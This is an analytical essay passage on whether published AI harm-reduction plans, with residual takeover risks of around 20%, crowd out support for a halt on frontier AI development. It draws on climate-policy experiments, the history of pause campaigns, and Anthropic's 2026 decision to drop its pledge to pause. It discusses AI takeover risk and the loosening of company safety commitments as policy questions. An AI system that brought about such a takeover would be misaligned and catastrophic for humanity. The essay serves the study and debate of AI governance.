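In the American study, support for the violent group was 0.79 points lower, about half a standard deviation, when the other group was peaceful. People also rated the violent group as slightly more extreme, although its description was identical. Halt advocates fear the same will happen to them. In Britain, however, the drop in support was small enough to be chance, and people didn't rate the violent group as any more extreme, while support for the peaceful group clearly rose.

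The American drop was about twice as large among people who sympathised with the environmental cause as among those who didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it fits the suspicion that a plan reduces support for a halt most among people who already worry about AI.

The American result may not apply directly to AI, for two reasons. First, the radicals in these stories rioted and destroyed property, and nobody knows whether a peaceful group with a drastic demand would suffer in the same way. Second, Dasch and colleagues compared having a peaceful neighbour with having a violent one, not with having none. The equivalent question for AI is whether MIRI looks more extreme beside Redwood Research than beside PauseAI, but halt advocates want to know whether MIRI would look less extreme if Redwood had published nothing.

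A better test would describe MIRI's treaty to all participants, also describe Plan A to half of them, and ask everyone how extreme the treaty seems and whether a politician could safely support it. The last question matters because these experiments measured how people felt about groups rather than the Overton window itself, and an official can dislike a group while adopting its policy.

Surveys around real protests have the same limitation. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab commissioned polls of the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the results in a scientific journal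 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

Support for climate policies also rose, but the rise was not linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab attributes it to COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which began the day before the blockade. The conference might also explain some of the goodwill towards Friends of the Earth. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) says that surveys like this one provide very little support for a radical flank effect.

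Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025, and their findings fit Overton's idea more closely. The press covered the group more than it covered Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, mostly as a matter of crime and disorder. Nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group over two years used the term "eco-zealots". Yet the protests made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to state their positions. Public opinion did not turn against Britain's net zero policies. When the group gave up disruptive protest in March 2025, it claimed to have won its demand for an end to new licences.

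Respectable environmental groups had spent decades making milder demands by less disruptive means, and the question of licences still reached the agenda. But Just Stop Oil's demand was far more moderate than its behaviour, whereas halt advocates are polite and ask for an enormous change.

### From a six-month pause to a proposed ban

The history of calls to slow or stop AI provides a rough check on the fear that moderate plans make a halt seem too extreme to consider. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest available, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs. When a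 reporter raised his warning at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore recalls asking AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause when she was starting PauseAI US, because the idea had polled well after the letter. They told her a pause was all but impossible because the public might agree with it but didn't care much about it, and the risk of extinction was too weird for politicians to touch. If the experts were right about 2023, a policy can have voters' approval and still be outside the window, because politicians also need to believe that voters will notice and reward them for it.

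In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Another call, *Pacing the Frontier*, came in July 2026, the same month as *AI 2040*.

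Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Amodei's company. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. These proposals fall far short of a halt, but Amodei was now asking for a slower pace, whereas in 2023, by Leahy and Alfour's account, he was portraying a moratorium as extreme.

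Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban is stronger evidence under Overton's test than a long list of signatures, because Sanders has to win elections. Still, he holds a safe seat in Vermont and has spent decades supporting policies that most senators avoid. His proposal shows that a senator can call for a ban, but a senator from a closely divided state might lose reelection for doing so.

Elmore lists other signs that the Overton window had moved by June 2026. By her account, Americans now rank the danger from AI as a more important issue than abortion or guns. Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI the country's highest and most urgent priority. The White House used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, which she describes as a partial pause. A former White House AI adviser who had wanted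 to "let the private sector cook" shared an article saying that development should stop at once if the companies' own warnings are true, and commented "Yes".

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Romney has left the Senate and no longer has to win elections. The former adviser agreed only that development should stop *if* the warnings are true, and someone who thinks the warnings are exaggerated can say that as a taunt. The export controls are the best evidence because an administration in office used them, though restricting access to one model is very different from forbidding anyone to build the next. Elmore is also a campaigner who wants her readers to feel that a pause is achievable, and her list leaves out politicians who haven't changed their positions.

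Even with those caveats, a halt was plainly easier to discuss in September 2026 than in March 2023. Harm-reduction plans multiplied over the same period, from the first safety frameworks and Shlegeris's talk in 2023 to Hobbhahn's and Greenblatt's plans in 2025. Demands for a halt also grew stronger, from a six-month pause to a prohibition. They should have faded if such plans reliably made it unacceptable to propose a halt.

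Halt advocates can answer that the window would have moved further without the plans, and nothing in this history can rule that out. They might also point out that by the summer of 2026 prominent calls were for "pacing" AI rather than stopping it, as one would expect if a respectable middle option had attracted people who were newly concerned. Amodei's change is hardly a loss for halt advocates, since he had been hostile to them and moved towards their position. They would have lost support if people who wanted a prohibition in 2025 settled for pacing in 2026.

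### How people received Plan A

In the reactions to *AI 2040* that Zvi collected, most critics of its Plan A treat the plan itself as the extreme proposal. Commenters rarely describe it as the sensible alternative to a halt.

The Axios reporter Ashley Gold summed up the plan's advice for avoiding dangerous outcomes as "slow everything down". Zvi thought this wasn't technically wrong but invited an obvious misreading, because AI still advances very fast under the plan. The misreading is convenient for halt advocates, because someone who knows only Gold's summary learns that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* want AI to slow down, but not that anyone is willing to run a 15% risk.

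The writer Ramez Naam listed Plan A's proposals and said that they violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against searches. He called them a recipe for authoritarianism, but said he favours third-party audits of AI companies. This is roughly how a radical flank is supposed to work, with Plan A as the radical option and audits as the reasonable one, although Naam may have supported audits long before he read Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start.

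A commenter on Zvi's post feared that Plan A's "temporary" pause would give technophobes the opening they need to shut AI down for good. Soares expects much the same from the plan, though he wants the opposite outcome from the commenter. Opponents who resist a plan because they think a halt will follow at least don't see the plan as a barrier to one.

Soares expects that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, when the honest answer would be to back off from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He thinks they would be unlikely to listen. But he can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning signs during Plan A and switching to a shutdown, so attempting the plan "doesn't look completely fatal". That switch depends on governments carrying out Plan A and learning from what goes wrong, so it gives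 no reason to think that merely publishing the plan brings a shutdown closer.

Not everyone inside AI companies was hostile to Plan A. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of it but called it very thoughtful, and he particularly liked its push for transparency and for spreading the technology widely. Halt advocates might see this as a warning, because those features have the least to do with stopping AI development, and a company that praised them could sound cooperative without slowing down.

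A writer who wanted readers to take the plan seriously collected these reactions soon after publication from people who argue about AI online. They don't show what legislators concluded. Still, very few people seem to have found Plan A comfortable, which makes one version of the objection look unlikely, namely that the plan is so comfortable that everyone settles on it and forgets about a halt.

### Events and the limits of steering

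The simplest explanation for the movement since 2023 is that AI became much more capable, and that plans and campaigns had little to do with it. Research assistants and coding systems that sounded like science fiction in 2023 are now in use, so it takes less imagination to accept a warning about superintelligence. Zvi remarks that the US government's response to Mythos, another powerful Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who is sceptical of the plan, observed that many of its measures were already under way, although people had thought the public would never wake up in time. The plan had only just come out, so it can't have caused those measures.

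Zvi cites Covid as an example of how quickly the Overton window can move. In January 2020 hardly any politician could have proposed closing most businesses, confining people to their homes and handing out trillions in cash. Within months governments had done all three because the alternative looked worse, even though nobody had spent years preparing voters for lockdowns.

Advances in AI capabilities explain why politicians want to act better than they explain which policies politicians choose. Scott Alexander justified releasing Plan A with Milton Friedman's view that officials in a crisis turn to whatever plan is ready. Russell sums up Overton's theory with a line of Friedman's about keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible becomes inevitable. If Friedman is right, events will determine when the window moves, and published proposals will influence which policy governments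 adopt. One could separate the two influences by looking for policy details that officials are unlikely to invent themselves. For example, a government that proposed destroying the data centres built under a failed treaty would probably have got the idea from *AI 2040*, and one that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations would probably have got it from MIRI.

A lack of other detailed proposals may therefore be a bigger problem for halt advocates than Plan A itself. MIRI has already addressed part of that problem by drafting a treaty.

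Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, so he suggested that both sides agree in advance on triggers, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them occur. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone could hold the two sides to it, because the field has rushed past earlier red lines with little thought. By the time the triggers occurred, the Overton window would have moved, and people would misremember where they had promised to stop.

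Deliberate attempts to move the Overton window have a poor record. In 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, some American activists hoped that the demand to "defund the police" would make smaller reforms look moderate. But they could not control how others used the slogan. Opponents attached it to Democrats in general, including many who had never supported it, and those Democrats spent much of the next two years disowning it. The Mackinac Center, which has more reason than most to believe that people can move the window deliberately, says that politicians rarely do so themselves. It says the window usually shifts as social norms slowly evolve, a process nobody easily controls from above.

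This is a problem for anyone who publishes a plan to make restrictions seem normal, and at least as much of a problem for anyone who wants a researcher to withhold one. Someone who wants a plan withheld has to predict how officials will read it, how voters and companies will respond to those officials, and whether a halt will look more or less extreme as a result. The experts Elmore consulted in Berkeley knew the field well and only had to guess what politicians would be willing to say about extinction within a few years, but they guessed badly.

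## Whether a partial remedy reduces support for a halt

A harm-reduction plan could reduce support for a halt even if the Overton window did not move. This could happen through crowding out, where support for a stronger measure falls because a weaker one is available. For example, a senator who believes that AI takeover is a real danger might vote for a halt if that were the only bill before her. If a colleague then introduced a second bill, based on a plan that leaves a 20% risk of takeover, she might vote for that one instead, feel that she had dealt with the problem and stop supporting the halt.

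Almost all the evidence on crowding out comes from other fields, especially climate policy, where researchers have argued about it for more than two decades. They often call it moral hazard, after the homeowner who takes less care to prevent fires once insured against them. They offer two explanations. The weaker remedy may make the problem seem less threatening and drastic action unnecessary. Or people may stay just as worried but hope that the cheaper remedy will let them avoid the expensive one. If a plan states its residual risk bluntly, the senator will probably stay worried. She may still hope to avoid the expense of a halt, unless the figure also convinces her that the plan isn't enough.

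### A green default and a carbon tax

The closest parallel to the AI case is *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), which reports six experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and described two ways to cut carbon emissions. One was a tax of $40 per ton, and the other was a rule that electricity companies must put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. This "green default" costs people almost nothing but achieves very little, because home electricity accounts for only a small part of emissions.

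In the first experiment, half of the 201 participants could either enact the tax or do nothing, and 70% enacted it. The other half could enact the tax, the default, both or neither. Only 55% of them enacted the tax, even though they could have enacted both.

The researchers repeated this comparison in the second and third experiments. In the last three, they compared people who voted on the tax before hearing about the default with people who voted on the default first.

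| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the default available or first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| Second, tax described mildly | 401 online participants | 72% | 63% |
| Second, costs of the tax spelled out | 399 online participants | 46% | 38% |
| Third, costs of the tax spelled out | 402 online participants | 45% | 26% |
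| Fourth | 409 online participants | 61% | 43% |
| Fifth | 321 public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Sixth | 379 online participants | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell by 8 to 19 points in all seven comparisons. Three of the drops, the two in the second experiment and the one in the sixth, could each be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that all seven were.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether people simply dislike enacting two policies at once by offering some participants a default for retirement savings instead of the green one. About 44% supported the carbon tax whether or not this unrelated default was available. The effect ran in only one direction, since about 86% of participants in the fourth experiment supported the green default whether or not they had already voted on the tax.

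The fifth experiment is the most relevant to the senator. The researchers emailed 4,455 graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half had held a job in which they influenced public policy. Hearing about the default first lowered the graduates' support for the tax about as much as it lowered the general public's, and the drop was also clear among those with policymaking experience.

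Hagmann and his colleagues think that the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. In the first experiment, participants rated the tax as considerably more painful than the default but no more effective, when in fact it is far more effective. People who knew that the tax would do more also became less willing to enact it when the default was available, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation.

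In the sixth experiment, the researchers corrected the mistake by telling one group that green defaults shift only a fraction of people to green energy, that homes produce a small part of emissions, and that the policy would therefore have very little effect. In that group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who heard about the default without this information. Support for the default hardly changed. Telling people that governments could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. In a Carnegie Mellon University release, Ho said that governments could use such defaults without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

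All of this evidence comes from short online surveys about hypothetical votes, in which participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Real policymakers hear from lobbyists and constituents before they vote, and have more time to notice that a cheap measure won't do much.

### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

Climate researchers have looked for the same effect with two kinds of technical remedy, but they agree much less about what they found. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with tiny particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Most experts see both as additions to emissions cuts, but critics fear the public will treat them as replacements.

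Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, found some support for that fear in a survey of 984 American adults. People who read about certain kinds of carbon removal found climate change less threatening, which reduced their support for policies to cut emissions. This is the first of the two explanations for crowding out. A few years later, the same four researchers ran two more studies of carbon removal, both experiments. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they described the technology differently, so they varied whether people also read about heat waves, floods and rising seas. Support for climate policy did not fall, according to CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*, a University of Michigan summary.

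Reading about solar geoengineering may even make people more willing to cut emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk and colleagues (2016) gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. People who had read about spraying particles into the stratosphere bought 4.6 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 among those who had read only about climate change and the usual responses to it. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans about a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not.

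Both differences could be due to chance, since they became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics and attitudes. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) object to how the researchers adjusted, because participants answered some of the attitude questions after reading about geoengineering. If the reading changed those attitudes, adjusting for them could distort the result.

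The more careful recent studies found little effect in either direction. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) hid the purpose of their experiment by also giving participants texts on abortion and gene editing. They asked 2,284 Americans about a carbon tax and gave them the chance to donate real money to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. Reading about solar geoengineering made no significant difference, and the sample was large enough to rule out a substantial effect. Antoan and colleagues asked 2,509 Americans about eight climate policies and found no significant change in average support. Merk and Wagner ran three experiments with appeals on the Facebook page of a large American environmental group, each with about 90,000 to 170,000 observations. Mentioning solar geoengineering had no effect on likes or newsletter sign-ups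 unless the message was extreme.

People seem to overestimate how much a partial remedy will reduce other people's efforts to fix the underlying problem. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) had participants play either citizens or policymakers in a climate game. Geoengineering didn't make the citizens contribute less, but the policymakers expected it to, which made them more reluctant to use it. In a later group experiment by Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), the prospect of solar geoengineering generally led people to cooperate more on cutting emissions. A halt advocate who advises a researcher against publishing a plan is in much the same position as the policymakers in the 2022 game. She is acting on a prediction that other people will do less, and the policymakers who predicted this were too pessimistic.

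### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how nearly sufficient the remedy sounded. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that geoengineering can reduce support for cutting emissions, depending on how it is described. According to Antoan and colleagues, support fell when people read a highly optimistic account, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", but not when they read a moderate one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo instead describe a more general fall whose size varied with the description. Seth Werfel (2017) found a similar effect without any new technology. Reminding people of the energy they had already saved at home lowered their support for government action on climate change if they thought such savings were sufficient progress.

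The green default fits this pattern. The researchers did not claim that it would solve climate change, but participants rated it at least as effective as the tax, so they saw it as close to an adequate substitute. When the researchers told them that it was far from an adequate substitute, support for the tax recovered.

Remedies also differ in how frightening they are. Filling the stratosphere with particles sounds much more alarming than a renewable electricity plan. Merk and colleagues concluded that people bought more offsets because they wanted to make geoengineering less likely. Even participants who said they had not become more alarmed about climate change bought more, which suggests that they feared the remedy as well as the problem. In the survey by Antoan and colleagues, people who read about solar geoengineering became more concerned about global warming and less confident that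 technology could solve it without emission cuts. It can be reasonable to infer that a problem is severe from learning that scientists are seriously considering a drastic remedy.

A third difference is that Hagmann's participants could enact the weaker remedy, whereas people in the geoengineering studies mostly just read about one. This difference can't explain much of the drop in support for the tax. People who have just voted for a green default may feel they have done their part, but support fell about as far when people read about both policies before voting on either.

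Nobody seems to have varied all three features in one experiment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for sufficiency, because Raimi's team varied the description of a single technology and Hagmann's team varied what people knew about a single default. The evidence for fear is weaker because it comes mainly from identifying afterwards which participants had changed their behaviour.

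### Which remedy a safety plan resembles

A plan that openly leaves a 20% chance of takeover is more like the default with its limits disclosed than like the optimistic account of geoengineering. Readers of the plan learn that the remedy falls short, and this sort of information restored support for the carbon tax. If people respond to AI plans as they did to the default, stating the residual risk honestly should protect support for a halt, and omitting the figure would do more damage than including it.

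The parallel isn't exact, though. Hagmann's participants learned that the default would achieve very little, whereas the imaginary researcher's plan would cut the risk of takeover from 45% to 20%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still appalling. She can truthfully say that the plan removes more than half the risk, or that it leaves a one-in-five chance of takeover. Readers may be more likely to think the problem is mostly solved if they see the first description. The climate experiments don't show how people respond to a remedy that is both powerful and inadequate.

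Timing may also matter. Hagmann's participants read about the default's weakness moments before they voted on the tax, so it was hard to forget or explain away. An AI plan might come out two years before a legislature considers a halt, and by then the senator may know it only from a briefing that omits the 20% risk figure. She would then be like the participants who heard about the default without being told it was weak, whose support for the tax was 8 to 19 points lower. Zvi's list of what most people will retain of Plan A contains no risk figure, which gives some reason to expect this.

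The plans also differ in cost and in how frightening they are. Hobbhahn's plan costs voters almost nothing, so it would appeal to an official who wants to avoid the expense of a halt. Plan A, which includes a treaty and inspections, would save that official much less, and the mass unemployment in its story may frighten readers. Some may react to it as Merk's participants reacted to the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere, and support a halt partly so that nobody has to try Plan A. The climate evidence therefore suggests that cheap, technical plans for companies are the most likely to reduce support for a halt, especially if people hear about them without being told what risk would remain.

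A government can adopt both the default and the tax, but it can't halt frontier training and supervise it at the same time, although it could follow a plan for continued development until it was ready to halt. Some of the people who stop supporting a halt will therefore do so because they prefer the plan. Halt advocates couldn't attribute that to a misunderstanding, as Hagmann's team could when people overrated the default.

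A fall in survey support also doesn't translate directly into a fall in the chance of a halt, which is what the break-even loss measures. Losing 9 points might make no difference to legislators if a halt had 80% support, but could be decisive if it had 52%. Merk and colleagues add that politicians and interest groups might use geoengineering as a reason to do less even if the public doesn't. An AI company could use a harm-reduction plan the same way, whatever voters thought of it.

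### An experiment on distraction

The best-known experiments on a related worry about AI tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, as many critics have argued. They didn't test the effect of remedies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did throughout.

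Hoes and Gilardi's result is good news for anyone who wants to warn the public about takeover, but it doesn't show whether a partial remedy reduces support for a halt. They tested whether concern about one problem displaces concern about another, whereas crowding out happens when one remedy displaces another for the same problem. A voter can worry about both biased software and human extinction, but she has a reason to drop a demanding remedy if an easier one seems sufficient. The participants also saw headlines rather than a plan, so nothing they read offered them a way to avoid a halt.

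### How to test crowding out with AI plans

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI safety plan and then measured their support for a halt, though one would be fairly easy to run. All participants would first read the same short description of an AI takeover and of a halt, including invented estimates that the risk of takeover is 45% if nothing changes and 5% under a halt. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to six groups.

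| Group | What people read next | What the group is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Shows how many people support a halt on its own |
| 2 | More about the danger of AI, with no remedy | Shows the effect of simply reading more about AI |
| 3 | A plan to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI | Shows whether any second policy lowers support |
| 4 | A harm-reduction plan with no risk figure | Imitates a plan whose figure has been lost in retelling |
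| 5 | The same plan, with the statement that it leaves a 20% risk | Imitates a plan that is open about its residual risk |
| 6 | The same plan and figure, with the author's statement that she would prefer a halt | Tests an explicit warning |

All six groups need to see the 45% figure at the start. Otherwise, only the people who read the plan would learn how bad the situation is without it, and their alarm might raise support for a halt enough to hide any drop caused by the plan.

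Each person would then vote yes or no on the halt, and those who had read about a second policy would vote on it separately. Separate votes let people support both policies, as Hagmann's participants could, and should also weaken the compromise effect.

Crowding out would mean less support for a halt in group 4 than in the first three groups. If support recovered in group 5, disclosure would work for AI plans as it worked for the default. If support fell further, that would be evidence for the halt advocates' first premise, because seeing the 20% would have made people more comfortable with going ahead. Support in group 6 would indicate whether an author can restore support for a halt by saying plainly what she prefers.

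The experiment needs a large sample. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development. If support starts at that level, researchers would need about 470 people per group, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point drop like the one in Hagmann's sixth experiment. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point drop, they would need about 1,550 per group, or 9,300 in all.

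Researchers could also borrow some precautions from the climate studies. They should ask how worried people are about AI before anyone reads a plan, to avoid the problem that Antoan and colleagues identified. They could hide the study's purpose by including questions on other topics, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did, and let people divide a small sum of real money between a campaign for a halt and a group that does safety research. Legislative staff and graduates of policy schools would be more informative than the general public, but harder to recruit. A sample of 641 people, the size of Hagmann's, would be large enough to compare only two of the groups, and only if they differed by at least 11 points.

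Much of the worry about AI plans depends on what gets lost when people retell them, which a second stage could test. The researchers would ask people in group 5 to summarise the plan in three sentences for a busy colleague. New participants would read only a summary, vote on the halt and write their own summary for the next person. After each step, the researchers could count how many summaries still mention the 20% and how many mention the 45% that makes it look good. If the 20% usually disappears by the second summary, a careful disclosure on page one would reach few of the people who vote on a halt, and authors might do better to put the figure in the plan's title.

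## Whether companies and governments have adopted a looser standard

If a company or a government wrote a plan's residual risk into its rules, the damage would last much longer than if a careless summary of the plan misled one minister. Halt advocates need something like this for their second premise, that policymakers and companies adopt a plan's residual risk as their own standard. Companies and governments publish many of their rules on AI, so anyone can look for signs of this.

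### Signs of influence

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a published plan loosened an official standard:

- An official document cites the plan or repeats its figure.
- The looser rule came after the plan.
- People who helped to write the rule name the plan as a reason.
- Nothing else explains the change better.

None of these is decisive. Officials rarely cite blog posts, and an engineer can pick up an idea from a colleague without knowing who had it first. Timing can rule out influence, since a plan can't have caused a rule that came before it, but it is weaker evidence that a plan did have influence, because many earlier plans had nothing to do with the rule.

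At least one voluntary document about AI risk, Anthropic's first safety framework from September 2023, does well on these tests. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So halt advocates are right that a document written by people who worry about AI can shape official rules within a couple of years. But only the practice of publishing a framework spread, because the frameworks didn't set a tolerable level of risk for others to adopt.

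### Acceptable levels without a number

A safety framework is mostly a company's promise to test each model for dangerous capabilities and to apply stricter safeguards if it finds any. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes filters to stop a model from helping someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

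Until February 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promised to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels if it needed ASL-3 safeguards but couldn't apply them immediately. It didn't give a number for acceptable risk in either promise. A company could use the same words whether it tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe or one in five, so nobody can show that its limit rose from, say, 1% to 10%.

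Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticised the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay that MIRI published but that gives their own views. They found that none of the frameworks specified how much residual risk the company considered acceptable or included a plan for estimating it. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where the companies try to avoid the mines they can detect but make almost no allowance for the ones they can't. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers didn't yet understand it well enough. They think a company could reasonably leave out a danger if it had shown the risk to be small, but not because it doesn't understand the danger.

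They want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to foresee, notice or contain a dangerous capability, and then the total risk that remains after all its safeguards. If that total risk exceeds the expected benefits, the company should stop. They expect critics to attack whatever numbers the companies publish, and say that this is largely the point.

This request is in tension with the objection to harm-reduction plans, which assumes that people will get used to a high residual risk. Collman and colleagues expect an honest figure for that risk to alarm people, deterring investors and making policymakers ask whether frontier AI companies should exist at all.

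### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The clearest case of a looser standard is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had previously implied that it would pause if it couldn't make a more capable model acceptably safe. It now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of very capable AI have a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe, but it no longer promises to have one itself before it continues.

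Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival.

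Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, and that the change affects future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable, though he appreciated its honesty.

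Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties:

- Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high.
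- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company probably couldn't build some of the stronger safeguards. RAND, a think tank, had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Executives said much the same to *TIME* magazine. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous threshold, because reaching it could force a pause.

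None of these explanations mentions a harm-reduction plan or a tolerable probability of takeover. The order of events doesn't suggest much influence either.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy allows it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens the exception, so that it may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
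| January 2025 | Hobbhahn publishes his plan |
| Later in 2025 | Greenblatt publishes his ranking of plans |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| July 2026 | The *AI 2040* team publishes Plan A |

Plan A came out too late to have affected the February decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the same argument about competition in almost the same words. Hobbhahn and Greenblatt published early enough to have had some influence in February, but Anthropic had already made an exception for competition in October 2024. Shlegeris gave his talk before that, in 2023, but the published version includes a note calling a 10–20% risk totally unacceptable for a company to impose unilaterally, so readers would have found little in it to justify a company doing so.

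Companies may give flattering reasons for their decisions, such as citing a collective action problem when they fear losing customers and investors. But a reader who distrusts Anthropic's explanation has more reason to suspect commercial motives than the influence of a blog post on its executives.

### Similar reasoning without influence

Halt advocates could point out that the new policy's reasoning closely resembles that of a harm-reduction plan. Under the policy, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Hobbhahn similarly took the race for granted and asked how one company could behave better within it.

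This way of counting can make it seem that nobody is responsible for a large risk. For example, five companies might be building similar AI, with a 30% chance of a takeover that would fall to 28% if any one of them stopped (these numbers are invented). Each company could truthfully say that it adds only two percentage points, but those contributions total 10 points, which leaves 20 of the 30 unaccounted for. All five could conclude that they were behaving responsibly while together imposing a risk that none of them would defend.

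Anthropic has set conditions for using this argument. If it thinks the industry is imposing high risk and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the decision. In effect, Anthropic has replaced a promise to endorse only acceptable risks with a procedure for tolerating worse ones.

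The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed the reasoning. Anyone who expects rivals to keep developing AI will ask what one company can do on its own, and Anthropic faced that question every day.

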